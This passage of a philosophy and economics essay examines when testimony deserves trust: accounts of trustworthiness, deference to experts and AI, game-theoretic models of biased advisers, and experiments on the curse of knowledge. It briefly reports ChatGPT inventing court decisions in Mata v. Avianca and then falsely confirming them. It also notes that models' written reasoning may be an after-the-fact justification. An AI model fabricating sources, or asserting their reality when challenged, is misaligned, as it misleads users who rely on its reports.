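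Fricker and Lackey disagree about what hearers should look for in a speaker. In *How to Make Invidious Distinctions Amongst Reliable Testifiers* (2015), Fricker argues that telling someone something means offering one's word, and that only a person who knows can properly do so. A hearer who takes a speaker's word is therefore committed to thinking that she knows. Lackey replied in *Reliability and Knowledge in the Epistemology of Testimony* (2015) that hearers should look for reliability. An inquirer who wants only a true answer can side with Lackey. But Fricker's standard describes a useful kind of speaker, one who keeps quiet or says she is guessing whenever she doesn't know.

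### Whether a reliable speaker is a trustworthy one

Several philosophers think that a speaker can be reliable without being trustworthy. In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), Annette Baier argued that the difference lies in goodwill. On her view, when we trust someone, we leave her able to harm us and expect her to have enough goodwill toward us not to. An investment adviser may give accurate advice only because an inspector is in the next room. Her client can rely on her while the inspector is there, but on Baier's view he would be unwise to trust her.

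Trusting someone isn't quite the same as relying on their goodwill. Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Patients reasonably trust surgeons who find them tiresome, provided the surgeons take their duties seriously. Goodwill is also too general to make anyone a good informant. The brother-in-law who recommended sleep presumably wished the man well, but that didn't make him a good source of advice.

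Katherine Hawley explains trust in terms of commitment rather than goodwill. In "Trust, Distrust and Commitment" (2014) she imagines a woman who regularly brings too much lunch to work because she misjudges quantities, and a colleague who regularly eats the leftovers. If she eats it all herself one day, the colleague goes hungry, but she hasn't let him down, because she never committed to feeding him. For Hawley, trusting someone means believing that they have a commitment and relying on them to meet it. In *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019) she concludes that a trustworthy person avoids having unmet commitments, both by meeting the ones they have and by not taking on ones they can't meet.

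On Hawley's account, competence therefore matters both for meeting a commitment and for judging whether to take it on. A family doctor who tells a patient that two drugs are safe together has committed herself to the truth of that claim. If she doesn't know, the trustworthy thing is to say so and look it up, however much she wants to help. This gives a moral reason to be aware of one's limits, which would otherwise look like a purely intellectual virtue. A well-meaning doctor who can't bring herself to say "I don't know" is untrustworthy in Hawley's sense, and more expertise won't change that, because there will always be questions she can't answer.

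If being trustworthy only means keeping one's commitments, a specialist who declines to give an opinion on anything is perfectly trustworthy, though nobody can depend on him for an answer. Karen Jones's "Trustworthiness" (2012) deals with this better. For Jones, a trustworthy person is competent in some area and, when someone is counting on her to do something, treats that as a strong reason to do it. A person with what Jones calls rich trustworthiness also reliably signals what others can and can't count on her for. Other people need these signals because they have to decide whom to trust before they find out how things go. Jones makes speakers partly responsible for helping others recognise when to trust them. A dermatologist at a party does this when she says, "I can tell you about the rash, but ask someone else about your knee."

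Jones's and Hawley's accounts give a reason to expect that knowledge alone won't make people behave in these ways. An expert on skin might not care who is counting on her, or might care but not notice that a listener takes her remark about his knee as a professional opinion. Neither Jones nor Hawley measures how often knowledgeable people behave in these ways.

### How much weight to give an expert's word

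Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an inquirer who has found a good source should set aside the opinions he already had. According to her pre-emption thesis, the fact that an authority believes something gives the inquirer a reason to believe it, and this reason replaces his other reasons rather than adding to them. She adapts the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority.

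*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) sets out the main argument for pre-emption, which is based on track records. An inquirer risks replacing a better answer with a worse one each time he lets his own view outweigh that of an authority who is right more often than he is. Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions, the authority is right 90% of the time and the inquirer 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions in a hundred, and she will be right on 27 of those. If he always adopts her answer, he will get 90 right. If he sides with himself in a random half of the disagreements, he will get 80.

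The argument depends on his having no such insight. Suppose that in five of the 34 disagreements he knows a relevant fact that she doesn't, such as a drug he takes and forgot to mention, and that he is right in four of the five. If he overrules her in those five and defers in the rest, he gets 93 right, which is more than he would get by always deferring, as pre-emption requires.

In "Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert" (2021), Lackey argues that pre-emption leaves people defenceless against an expert who uses his standing to exploit them. Larry Nassar, a doctor for the US women's gymnastics team, sexually abused patients and told them that it was medical treatment. He was an expert, and they had every ordinary reason to regard him as one. Under pre-emption, his word replaces a patient's own reasons about whether this is treatment, so her sense that something is wrong no longer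 counts, even though it may be all the evidence she has. Lackey thinks people should instead treat experts as advisers, whose opinions they weigh alongside their other evidence.

Defenders of pre-emption can reply that Zagzebski's thesis gives authority to what the expert believes, and a predator doesn't believe what he tells his victim. This is true, but the victim can't see what he believes. A better reply is that the doctor's judgement replaces the patient's own reasoning about medicine, since she is a worse judge of it, but evidence of his dishonesty still counts and can show that he isn't an authority she should follow. This works when that evidence is separate from the treatment, such as a complaint from another patient, but works badly when the treatment itself is the only sign of his dishonesty. The patient would then have to doubt him using her own view of what proper treatment is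 like, which pre-emption requires her to put aside.

Lange thinks that some AI systems qualify as authorities because they are better placed than their users to answer certain questions, and that people might therefore want to apply pre-emption to them. He argues that the usual objections to pre-emption are more serious in this case. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has taken their information into account. They may find it hard to notice when a system has shaped what they read and believe. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained verdict is left with no reasoning at all. Lange adds that AI systems don't show hesitation or self-doubt. That is truer of image classifiers than of chatbots, which can express doubt at length, though this helps only when the answer is actually doubtful.

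He proposes instead that an AI system's output should be one reason among others. A user should withhold or revisit deference in four circumstances:

- the question lies outside the area in which testers have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

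Otherwise, she defers.

This is closer to pre-emption than Lange suggests. The user normally just adopts the answer, and a follower of Zagzebski could accept the conditions about validation, bias and rival authorities as tests of whether the system is an authority. The disagreement is over the user's own reasons, where the arithmetic above supports Lange, provided users can tell when they know something the system doesn't. This is often hard when they can't inspect how the system works, although Lange points out that they can sometimes give it the missing information and ask again.

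Lange claims two further advantages, that doctors who must watch for exceptions keep using their skills and that accuracy as well as morality justifies human oversight. He thinks that few current systems meet the standard, and that medical imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation come closest. All of this assumes that people can spot the exceptions. If they overrule a good system at the wrong moments, they will do worse than if they had deferred blindly, and only trials can show whether this happens.

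### Standing behind one's words

Nassar's patients could accuse him, and a court could punish him. Some philosophers think that being answerable in this way is part of what makes something testimony. On the assurance view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, a speaker who tells a friend that the ice cream shop is open gives him a guarantee as well as evidence, and the guarantee is what justifies his belief. A guarantee has to be given intentionally, unlike a fingerprint at the shop, which is evidence even if someone left it by accident.

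Lackey objects with the example of Evelyn, who overhears a speaker tell a friend that a shop is open. Evelyn knows as much about the speaker as the friend does and is equally good at judging what people say. The speaker has guaranteed nothing to her, yet her belief that the shop is open seems just as well founded as the friend's, so the guarantee appears to make no difference to how likely the belief is to be true. It does affect what each of them can do if the shop turns out to be shut, since only the friend can complain that the speaker misled him. In *Norms of Credibility* (2018), Lackey accepts that people ought to treat persons and other sources differently in important ways, but argues that a single standard can still govern what to believe.

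In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) take the opposite side and apply it to AI. They start from Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an action, and so involves taking responsibility for defending it and acting consistently with it. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child doesn't grab a favourite toy and run, and has no idea what else would follow if it were true, so the words aren't a real assertion. Most writers on AI ethics agree that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. If asserting requires responsibility, then machines can't assert anything, and Sparrow and Flenady conclude that their outputs give nobody a reason to believe anything unless a human being vouches for the machine. They call this the testimony gap.

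Their own explanation of why machines can't be responsible is that holding someone responsible makes sense only if we can imagine that person feeling remorse. They say we tell remorse from mere irritation by faces, voices and bodies, which machines lack. They admit that this explanation is controversial, but say their argument requires only that readers accept, for whatever reason, that machines can't be responsible.

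Sparrow and Flenady borrow another of Brandom's examples to show what is missing, a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may never be wrong, but Brandom regards it as at most a measuring instrument. A person who says that something is red has committed herself to its being coloured and not green, and can be called on to explain herself. Sparrow and Flenady acknowledge that ChatGPT can often produce these further statements too, but they reply that it can't stop at a red light or be held responsible for failing to. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so the argument has to depend mainly on responsibility.

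The weakest step is the one from "machines can't assert" to "their outputs give no reason for belief". Brandom himself allows that someone can infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together. Nobody answers for tree rings, but they are excellent evidence of a tree's age. A thermometer doesn't become less accurate when its maker goes bankrupt. Sparrow and Flenady say that a person who has watched a machine over time may form beliefs from its outputs, so long as responsibility for them rests with her. But surely her beliefs are reasonable because of the machine's record, and her willingness to take the blame doesn't make them more so.

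The Internet Encyclopedia reports a related argument by Christopher Green. A customer gets an automated call about suspicious activity on his credit card. He can clearly gain knowledge from the call. His belief has the same content as if a clerk had called, he forms it with the same abilities, and the experience may be indistinguishable. Green thinks it would be pointless to classify the two beliefs differently, so he counts the machine's message as testimony. Others find it obvious that testimony is an act by a conscious speaker. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, discusses a compromise by Ori Freiman, who places AI outputs between human speech and instrument readings and calls them "quasi-testimony". Weng Hong thinks the extra category is unnecessary and defends plain "AI testimony". The choice of term affects little that a user needs to know.

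A machine's makers can answer for what it produces even if the machine can't. Sparrow and Flenady agree that designers, manufacturers or regulators may vouch for a machine, and that this is what usually happens when people think they are relying on the machine alone. They worry that those who vouch for it may have no way to check individual outputs. If somebody challenges an output, replying "the machine said so" excuses the person who vouched for the machine but doesn't show that the output was right. It may also be unjust to hold people responsible for claims they never made and couldn't have checked.

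This worry is serious, but it applies to many things that companies sell. A drug manufacturer tests samples rather than every tablet, controls the process and pays if the tablets turn out to be contaminated. The maker of an AI system could likewise answer for how often it goes wrong and for warning users about known faults, without claiming to have checked each sentence. Sparrow and Flenady come close to accepting this. They say that someone with a record of sound judgement who has watched a machine perform reliably can vouch for it without explaining its inner workings. They compare the standards for vouching to judge-made law, which later judges can always revise. They also insist that reliability isn't the only thing to answer for. When police use a system's predictions to justify arrests in a community that they have long over-policed, engineers can testify that the system works as designed,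 but whether the police should act on it is a question for everyone affected.

Answerability seems useful to inquirers as an incentive, since fear of complaints and lawsuits makes a human adviser more careful. A thermometer has no incentives, but the company that decides how to train a chatbot and what to tell customers about it does. Answerability can therefore have this practical benefit even if the machine feels no remorse, as long as someone can sue the company.

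### Requirements on AI systems

Two papers from 2026 turn accounts of trustworthy testimony into requirements on AI systems. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, draw on Baier, Craig and Lackey, among others, for the idea that a trustworthy speaker is competent and responsive to the audience's situation. They ask what a system must provide for a particular user to have good grounds for relying on a particular output, and set aside whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions. They assume basic accuracy and add three conditions.

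| Condition | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Epistemic humility | Show where its competence runs out, and say what the user should do about it |
| Epistemic access | Let the user inspect, question and challenge the basis of an answer |
| Resistance to epistemic injustice | Give people's knowledge and needs due weight, whoever they are |

Meeting one condition well can't make up for failing another. For example, a system that shows all its sources still misleads its users if it sounds certain about claims based on weak ones.

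Karnatak and colleagues illustrate humility with *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in which two lawyers submitted a filing that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When others questioned the decisions, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were. A test of only the first answer would miss this second failure, so the humility condition covers whole conversations, including requests for reassurance. Access requires more than citations, because a lawyer can quickly discover that a case doesn't exist but has to read a real case closely to find out that it doesn't support the claim. Karnatak and colleagues take their example of injustice from a benchmark in which a psychiatrist got detailed guidance on reducing a drug dose safely, while a patient with the same clinical problem got a generic referral. Whatever the right policy on such questions, the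 system evidently could give the guidance, and its reply to the patient didn't disclose that.

They also report a difficulty with humility from AVA-AI, a system that answers professionals' questions from a fixed collection of reports. When the collection held about 50 reports, the system declined to answer between 40% and 70% of the time, and users took the refusals as a sign that it wasn't much good. After the collection grew to over 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users began to read a refusal as a judgement about the evidence. The system had also become more useful, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from rarer refusals. But the case suggests that admitting ignorance makes a source more credible only if people have already seen it answer well.

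*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, discusses systems that look for information and act on it with little supervision. To be competent, a system should not only get facts right but also distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, explain why experts disagree, and update related beliefs when it learns something new. To be falsifiable, it should record the evidence and tools it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. The record must reflect how the system really reached the answer, and the paper notes that the reasoning current models write out may be a plausible justification produced after the answer was already determined. Virtuous behaviour includes truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge and readiness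 to revise one's views. The paper counts a system as having these virtues if it reliably behaves as if it did, regardless of its internal processes.

Neither paper, then, requires goodwill. Both judge a system by its output, as Lackey judges Stella by what she says, and design and testing are meant to secure what sincerity secures in an honest person. Stella is reliable only where somebody else has fixed what she says, which is a reason to test such systems on questions that nobody prepared them for. Both papers set out principles rather than measurements, and Karnatak and colleagues say plainly that theirs isn't a scoring scheme. How much warning about uncertainty is enough, for instance, remains a matter of judgement in each setting.

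*Architecting Trust* also considers who should answer for errors. It observes that people trust human experts partly because of peer review, professional rewards for truthfulness and penalties for dishonesty, and that AI agents need something comparable. It proposes technical records showing who produced a piece of information, why, and on whose authority, including which AI agent did the work. With such records, a person misled by a chain of AI agents could trace the error to someone able to answer for it. The paper acknowledges that the same records could help governments or companies keep people under surveillance.

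## Mathematical models of an informed adviser

A speaker who knows the answer may have reasons to distort it, as people expect of anyone who is selling something. Economists have used simple mathematical models of advice to quantify how much this matters. In several of them, even a mild conflict of interest keeps much of what the adviser knows from reaching the listener.

### What a "yes" is worth

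The reciprocal of Jäger and Shackel's x measures how strongly a speaker's "yes" supports that answer. It is the probability that she says "yes" if the true answer is yes, divided by the probability that she says "yes" if the true answer is no. The hearer should multiply his odds that the answer is yes by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves his odds unchanged.

Suppose a man asks a heating engineer whether his boiler needs replacing. She can tell correctly 95% of the time, whether or not it does, but she also sells boilers. She gives her honest opinion 60% of the time and otherwise says yes regardless. She therefore says yes with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 = 0.97 if the boiler needs replacing and 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.43 if it doesn't, a ratio of about 2.3. The man's untrained neighbour is right only 75% of the time but always says what he thinks, so the ratio for him is 0.75/0.25 = 3. If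 the man starts at even odds, a yes from the engineer makes him 69% confident that the boiler needs replacing, and a yes from the neighbour makes him 75% confident.

More training wouldn't fix this. Even if the engineer never made a mistake, her ratio would be 1/0.4 = 2.5, still below the neighbour's. With her present skill, she would need to be candid about 71% of the time to match him.

Her "no" deserves more weight than her "yes", the answer she profits from, because she says "no" only when she is being honest. She is 19 times as likely to say it if the boiler is fine as if it isn't, so it lowers the chance that the man needs a new one from 50% to 5%. The neighbour's "no" lowers it only to 25%. If the man starts at even odds and follows the engineer's advice, he will be right 77% of the time, compared with 75% if he follows the neighbour's. The engineer is still slightly the better source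 overall, but she has lost nearly all the advantage of her training.

The arithmetic is the same if 60% of engineers are always candid, 40% always say yes, and the man can't tell which kind he has. A yes from a competent, candid engineer then has a likelihood ratio of only 2.3 for him, though it would be 19 if he could recognise that she was candid.

### An adviser who wants a little more

Many questions have more than two possible answers, so an adviser can exaggerate slightly instead of lying outright. The standard model of this is in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) works through its simplest version, which needs only school algebra.

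In one model, a homeowner asks a roofer how much of his roof to replace. The right share, which economists call the state, is a number between 0 and 1. The roofer knows it exactly, while the homeowner starts out thinking every value is equally likely. He wants to replace exactly the right share, and his loss is the square of his error. She wants him to replace slightly more, the right share plus b, and her loss is the square of the distance from that amount. He knows b, which is her bias. Her words don't directly affect her loss, and he can't check them. After hearing her advice, he decides how much to replace.

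Let b be 0.1. If he believed whatever figure she gave, she would say 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. He can foresee this and subtract 0.1, but then she would add 0.2, and so on. No exact figure survives this. What can survive is a vaguer answer. Suppose she says only "a little" or "a lot", depending on whether the truth is below or above some cutoff c. On hearing "a little" he replaces c/2, the middle of the lower range, and on hearing "a lot" he replaces (1 + c)/2. For this to be stable, a roofer who finds the truth exactly at c must not care which she says, so her favourite share, c + b, must lie halfway between his two responses:

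c + b = c/2 + 1/4, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

Suppose the adviser wants 0.1 more of the roof replaced than needs it (b = 0.1). The cutoff between "a little" and "a lot" is then 0.3, and the owner replaces 0.15 of the roof if she says "a little" and 0.65 if she says "a lot". If the truth is 0.25, she wants 0.35 replaced, which is nearer to 0.15, so she honestly says "a little". If the truth is 0.35, she wants 0.45, which is nearer to 0.65, so she honestly says "a lot". She tells him nothing false, but he doesn't learn the exact figure she knows.

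His average loss after hearing her equals the variance that remains. The variance is 1/12, or about 0.083, before he asks and (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, afterwards. Suppose he also has a friend with no stake in the matter, who can see only whether the right share is more or less than half. Asking the friend leaves a variance of 0.5²/12, or about 0.021, so the friend is the better person to ask.

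She can't do better by using more words. Under Wolitzky's general rule for the cutoffs, each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. With b = 0.1, three ranges would together be more than 1.2 wide, but the scale is only 1 long.

| Roofer's bias | What she can convey | Variance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact share | 0 |
| 0.05 | Which of three ranges, divided at 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
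| 0.1 | Below or above 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | Below or above 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing | 0.083 |

So the roofer is a better adviser than the friend only if her bias is below about 0.066. Other patterns of talk are possible, including one in which he ignores her and she talks at random. Sobel and Crawford show that, before the adviser learns the truth, both sides prefer the most informative pattern, and the figures in the table apply when they settle on it. The roofer loses as much from her vagueness as he does, because her average loss is his plus b². At b = 0.1 she loses 0.041, but she would lose only 0.01 if she could commit to telling the exact truth.

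The roofer's bias and precision together spoil the exchange. Suppose another roofer has the same bias of 0.1 but can tell only which quarter of the scale the truth lies in, and the owner knows this. If it lies in the lowest quarter, her best guess is 0.125 and she would like him to replace 0.225. Telling the truth gets her 0.125, which is closer to that than the 0.375 she would get by claiming the next quarter up. So she tells the truth, here and in every other quarter, and leaves a variance of about 0.005. The roofer who knows the exact share leaves six times as much. Wolitzky explains in a similar example that an adviser who knows only a few coarse possibilities can't shade her answer "just a bit". This is probably the clearest case in which learning more makes someone a worse source, although it depends on the owner knowing how little she can see.

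The model also takes the adviser's knowledge as given. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) assumes instead that acquiring it takes time and effort, as when a doctor runs tests. Pei finds that the adviser acquires only the information she will pass on, so she tells everything she knows. Her bias still does harm, because it gives her less reason to find things out.

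An adviser with a large bias can still be credible on some questions. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two products and wants to sell one of them, but doesn't care which. The buyer can't rely on what she says about their quality in general, because she would praise them whatever they were like. But she gains nothing by misleading him about which is better, so he can believe her about that. If the values of the two products and of buying nothing are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, her advice raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds and also makes the buyer better off.

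### Advisers who want to look well informed

Unlike the roofer, some advisers don't care what the inquirer decides but care a good deal about seeming to know their subject. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, prove that this concern for reputation usually doesn't make them truthful.

Suppose a doctor examines lumps, 90% of which are harmless, and her examination gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the lump is harmless or serious. Of 1,000 patients, 900 have harmless lumps, and 180 of those look worrying to her. The other 100 have serious lumps, and 80 of those look worrying. So when a lump looks worrying to her, the chance that it is serious is 80 in 260, or 31%. That is three times the chance before the examination, and any patient would want to know. But later test results will contradict her 69% of the time if she reports that the lump looks worrying,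 and only 31% of the time if she says it is harmless. Being contradicted makes her look less able, so a doctor who wants only to look able says "harmless" whatever she finds, and a patient who understands this learns nothing from her.

Giving the odds wouldn't protect the doctor's reputation. A patient who hears "31%" can work out that the lump looked worrying to her, and if it turns out to be harmless, he will think less of her examination.

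In this two-outcome version, the doctor reports honestly as long as the patient's starting probability lies between 20% and 80%, the range in which her examination can change which answer is more likely. Outside that range, she reports what everybody expects. Her warnings therefore disappear when the danger is rare, which is often when a patient most needs an expert. Ottaviani and Sørensen then let the adviser's evidence vary continuously, and find that she reports it exactly only in special cases, such as when it is perfect or pure noise. In their main examples, she is tempted to move her report towards the expected answer, because a surprising reading looks like a mistake. *Professional Advice*, their earlier paper on a related model, finds that at most two different messages get through, so the hearer learns which way the evidence points but not how strongly.

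The results change if the adviser knows her own ability. An able doctor may then be confident enough to contradict the expected answer, which signals that she is able. Weaker doctors sometimes copy her, which dilutes the signal but doesn't destroy it. In the examples that Ottaviani and Sørensen work out, the adviser now conveys some information however strong the hearer's expectations are. But able experts have more extreme opinions on average, so if hearers expect an expert to state her opinion truthfully, she is tempted to exaggerate it to look more able.

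Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory in a laboratory. As predicted, people told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain and when their evaluators assumed they were truthful. The experiment also produced behaviour that standard theory doesn't predict.

This complicates the case for answerability. Fear of being proved wrong makes an adviser more careful about finding the answer, but it can also make her less willing to pass on an unpopular one. Her willingness depends on what people blame her for. For example, a patient who blames his doctor for every false alarm discourages her from warning him at all.

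### When the inquirer knows about the interest

Doctors who profit from treatment, lawyers who charge by the hour and politicians who explain their own record are all in something like the roofer's position. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, calls these situations "strategic expertise contexts". One person knows a subject far better than the other, both of them know this, and their interests differ enough to give the hearer some reason not to trust the expert completely. Guerrero suspects that much of the testimony people depend on comes from such contexts, though he admits that nobody has counted. Philosophers of testimony have mostly discussed strangers giving directions, where neither expertise nor self-interest is involved.

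He points out that expertise makes a speaker more likely to be right, but also makes it harder for the hearer to judge whether what she says is plausible, and only another expert can confirm it. He concludes that in these contexts nobody is entitled to believe something on an expert's word alone, and that her word doesn't pass on knowledge even if she has it, because the hearer could so easily have come to believe something false.

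Sobel and Crawford's model suggests that this is too strong. Despite the roofer's interest, the owner who hears "a little" can be certain that the right share is below 0.3, because he knows what her interest is and can see that it gives her no reason to say "a little" when the share is higher. He does not, however, learn the exact share. Guerrero could rightly answer that real homeowners seldom know an adviser's bias to one decimal place.

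He also thinks that disclosing interests is far from sufficient, since people usually know already that a salesperson wants a sale. The roofer's case supports him. The owner knows her bias exactly and allows for it perfectly, and he still ends up worse off than if he had asked his half-informed friend. Disclosure helps a hearer discount what an adviser tells him, but it can't recover what she left out. (Whether real people discount correctly is a separate matter, which experiments have tested.)

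Guerrero finds limits in the other remedies too. Credentials are evidence of competence but only weak evidence of sincerity. Track records help with both, if an inquirer can find and understand them. Agreement among experts helps only if they don't all have the same incentives. In the boiler example, if two engineers both say yes and their lapses from candour are independent, the combined ratio is 2.3 squared, or about 5. If the same sales bonus makes both say yes on the same occasions, the combined ratio is about 2.3, hardly more than for one engineer.

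Guerrero would like a public database of experts' credentials, successes and lapses of honesty, from which courts and journalists could pick experts at random, so that nobody could choose the ones who suited them. Another approach is to change experts' incentives. His example is the Chinese airline officials responsible for preparing their computers for the year 2000, who were on a plane at midnight and so had their own safety at stake. Guerrero notes that this approach works only if outsiders can see whether the expert succeeded, and that it removes the need to trust her rather than giving people a reason to trust her.

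### Trusting hearers, longer talks and second opinions

The hearers in these models reason perfectly, which isn't always an advantage. Suppose the homeowner does whatever the roofer recommends. With a bias of 0.1, she asks for a tenth more of the roof than he needs, unless that would exceed the whole roof, and his average loss is just under 0.01. The suspicious owner loses 0.031. This supports Zagzebski's advice to let an authority's view replace one's own, but only while the bias is small. If the bias is 0.5, the trusting owner loses about 0.17, twice what he would lose by ignoring her. So the right policy depends on the size of the bias, which is known in the models but which most inquirers have to guess.

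These models also assume a single exchange. In *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017), the adviser and the hearer keep talking about the same question. She first says whether the answer lies in a middle range. If it doesn't, whether they continue depends on a lottery that neither of them controls, and if they do, she says which end it is at. The risk that the talk will stop early deters her from claiming an extreme answer when the truth is in the middle. This arrangement conveys some information at biases up to about 0.35, whereas a single message conveys none once the bias reaches 0.25. At a bias of 0.5 or more, even a neutral mediator can't help. In *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk*, the hearer instead chooses a series of tests whose results only the adviser sees. Because she learns the truth in small steps, she has no reason to lie at any of them, and he can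 learn the answer very precisely within part of the range.

Proof makes more difference than conversation. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models in which advisers can say anything without penalty and models, in a tradition begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which they can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose the roofer can show photographs of the damage. She will show them if the whole roof needs replacing, so if she shows nothing, the owner infers that the damage is less than total. A roofer who found slightly less damage then has a reason to show her photographs too, and the same reasoning applies at each lower level of damage. The owner would therefore learn as much from her silence as from the photographs. But this works only if he knows that she has photographs. If she might not have been able to get onto the roof, he can't tell whether she is silent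 because the damage is slight or because she has nothing to show.

In theory, several advisers can be much better than one. Wolitzky shows that if two advisers both know the truth, the hearer can sometimes get them to reveal it by threatening to respond to conflicting reports with an action both would hate. He adds that the underlying assumption isn't necessarily realistic, and it plainly fails if the advisers can agree on a story beforehand. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which extra advisers, or better outside information, lead each adviser to reveal less, so that the hearer can end up worse off. Competition also needn't help when advisers want to look able. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that caring about one's reputation relative to rivals leaves an expert's reports unchanged, provided that the experts' evidence is independent and the rewards don't depend simply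 on who ranks first.

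## Laboratory experiments on experts' explanations and advice

In the economic models, an adviser withholds information only when she has a reason to. If she wants what the hearer wants, she tells him what she knows and he understands it. Psychologists have tested whether skilled people are this helpful when they have nothing to gain by misleading anyone.

### Good players and good advice

Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022), in *Tips From the Top*, used a game called Word Scramble. Players have 60 seconds to find as many words as they can by linking touching letters in a four-by-four grid, using no square twice in a word. More than 1,100 people played three rounds online, and most then said they would like advice from the best players.

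Another 100 people then played six rounds each and wrote advice for future players. The best players thought they had written the best advice. To test this, Levari and colleagues had 2,085 new people play six rounds. After the first round, some of them read advice from one randomly chosen adviser, while the rest read nothing. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice—They Just Give More* reports that people did better after reading advice, but the best players' advice helped no more, on average, than anyone else's. An experiment with darts showed a similar pattern.

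Readers still rated the best players' advice as more helpful, although they knew nothing about who had written it. To find out why, two assistants who didn't know the purpose of the study coded the advice for seven properties, such as how articulate, authoritative or obvious it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful readers found the advice and how much they thought they had improved. The best players made more suggestions, but the number of suggestions was unrelated to how much the advice actually helped.

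Levari and colleagues offer three explanations for why the best players didn't help more. The players may no longer think consciously about the basics and so forget to mention them, just as someone who has played baseball since childhood may not think to tell a beginner about grip. They may know what they do but describe it badly. Long advice may also contain more than anyone can put into practice. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, though the last fits the finding that extra suggestions made no difference.

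Readers had only five one-minute rounds in which to use the advice. Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, notes that longer advice might have helped if they had had more practice. The top-performing advisers also weren't experts in the usual sense, since they had only done well at a word game for six minutes. And the studies tested advice on how to do something. Young notes that a billionaire investor who can't teach anyone to invest may still have good tips on what to buy, and a lot of testimony is more like those tips. A strong Word Scramble player can probably tell a beginner whether "qua" is a word, even if she is no use as a coach.

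### Judging what other people know

A player who forgets to mention grip shows what economists and psychologists call the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of judging what others don't know when you know it yourself. The blog Conversable Economist quotes Steven Pinker's description of an eminent biologist who gave a general audience a talk full of jargon. Everyone except the biologist could see that nobody understood it, and he was surprised and rather annoyed when the host asked him to be clearer.

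Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, found a way to measure the effect. They gave 51 business students reports on eight companies and asked them to predict each company's earnings per share for 1980. They then showed the same reports to other students, this time with the true 1980 figure filled in, and paid them for accurately guessing the first group's average prediction. The right approach is to ignore the true figure, because the first group hadn't seen it. Camerer and colleagues describe how far people fall short of this with a weight, w:

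guess = w × true figure + (1 − w) × first group's average prediction

A w of 0 means the guesser has ignored what only he knows, and a w of 1 means he assumes that everybody knows it. Suppose a company earned $3.66 a share and the first group predicted $3.40 on average. Someone who guesses that this average was $3.53 has a w of 0.5.

Camerer and colleagues use one of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, to suggest how this might happen. According to the company's report, an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share, and the effect should be smaller in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. A reader who knows this will probably think the remark about the acquisition made the rise easy to predict, and assume that the first group saw its importance, although for them it was one remark among many.

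Students who guessed the first group's average prediction alone gave the true figure too much weight, although they earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of the right answer. Telling them the right answer after each guess didn't help. All of them were paid, so the experiment can't show whether money helps a little. The bias was about half as large among students who bought and sold certificates worth the first group's average prediction. Camerer and colleagues found that the less biased traders had a fair idea that they were less biased and traded slightly more often, which probably pulled the others towards the right price. The traders and the students who guessed alone came from different business schools, so the comparison isn't perfect. Even if trading does halve the bias, doctors explain diagnoses without a market to correct them.

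In the best-known demonstration, from her 1990 Stanford dissertation, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythms of famous songs on a table for listeners to identify. The tappers predicted that listeners would identify about half of the songs, but they identified only 3 out of 120. Listeners heard only the taps, without the tune that the tappers had in their heads.

These people knew one fact or one tune that others didn't, which is much less than expertise. Pamela Hinds (1999) studied something closer to expertise by asking people with different amounts of experience with mobile phones to predict how long beginners would take to do an unfamiliar task. The most experienced people made the worst predictions. They underestimated the time the most, and techniques meant to correct the bias didn't help them. People with moderate experience predicted more accurately. If this holds more widely,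 a second-year student may be better than the professor at judging how long a first-year will need.

People remember their own past ignorance poorly, so experts may not remember what it was like to be beginners. Before President Nixon's visit to China in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were. Some weeks after the trip, they asked the students to recall their answers. Students were more likely to think they had predicted an event if they believed it had happened. Beginners don't always correct experts, either. The management website Think Insights suggests that junior staff often keep quiet when a senior colleague makes no sense, for fear of seeming unprepared, and that the colleague takes their silence for understanding.

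### Whether experts lean too much on their own knowledge

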